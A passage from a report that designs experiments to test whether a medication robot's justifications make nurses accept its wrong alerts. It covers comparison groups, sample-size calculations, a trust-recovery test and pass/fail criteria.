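| Filler | "The robot assessed the situation and followed its procedure before calling you." | Shows whether any text that sounds like a reason has an effect |
| Explanation | Times of the refusal and warning, the drug, and how sure the robot was | Shows whether checkable facts help |
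| Justification | The same facts and the duty that decided | Shows what the appeal to values adds |

Each group also sees 10 alerts about cases on which ethicists disagree, such as a competent woman who refuses a minor drug. These cases have no correct answer, so the error count excludes them. They test whether the justification moves nurses toward the robot's position.

The main measures are how many wrong alerts the nurses accept and how many correct ones they dispute. Ratings of trust before and after the session, and of blame for individual decisions, are secondary. The test should also record how often each nurse opens the chart or the photograph. *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* (Ferrario and Loi, 2022) connects trust with a reduced need to monitor a system, so less frequent checking is a behavioural sign of trust. A nurse who checks less but catches as many errors has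 saved time, whereas one who also catches fewer errors trusts the robot more than its reliability warrants.

If the number of wrong alerts a nurse accepts has a standard deviation of 2 and the explanation makes no difference, a test with about 63 nurses per group has an 80% chance of ruling out an average increase of one wrong alert accepted per nurse. The manufacturer would need about 250 nurses in total. It could drop the filler group to save money, but it could not then tell whether an effect came from the reasons given or merely from the presence of a sentence.

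Older people who resemble the intended patients read a leaflet that says what a drug does, then act out refusing a dose, using dummy pills. Half read about a heart drug and half about a vitamin tablet. The robot responds with either a bare reminder or its justification, and the participants say whether they would now take the pill. Researchers should not run this test on a patient's real medication, and they should tell participants afterwards which of the robot's statements were wrong.

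*Recovery of trust.* Other participants see the robot call the nurse and rate their trust in it before the call, after the call and after the justification. In one version, the patient did refuse a heart drug, and participants may disagree about whether the robot should have called. In another, a photograph shows that she had swallowed the pill. Suppose trust falls from 5 to 3 on a seven-point scale after the call, and the justification brings it back to 4.5 in both versions. Participants would then have ignored clear evidence of a mistake in the version with the photograph.

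Any of these results would count as failure:

- Nurses who get the justification accept more than 2 of the 10 wrong alerts on average, or dispute more than 3 of the 30 sound ones.
- The 95% confidence interval for the difference from the decision-only group includes an increase of one accepted error or more.
- The justification makes people as much more willing to take the vitamin tablet as the heart drug.
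- Trust recovers as far after a visible mistake as after a contested but sound decision.

Higher trust, satisfaction or compliance can't offset a failure. The explanations in the invented example would fail under these rules because nurses who received them followed 90% of the wrong recommendations.

A pass would be limited evidence, because one alert in four is wrong in this test and nurses may search less carefully in real service, where errors are rare. An hour-long session also can't show what happens after the robot has given the same justification every morning for three months. The manufacturer should therefore follow up with a trial of several weeks in which simulated errors are rare and the nurses know that some will occur.

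If only the justification group fails, the manufacturer can remove the sentence about the duty from the alert and let the nurse open that sentence after she has decided for herself. She would then have checked the facts before reading the justification, and she could still dispute the robot's values.
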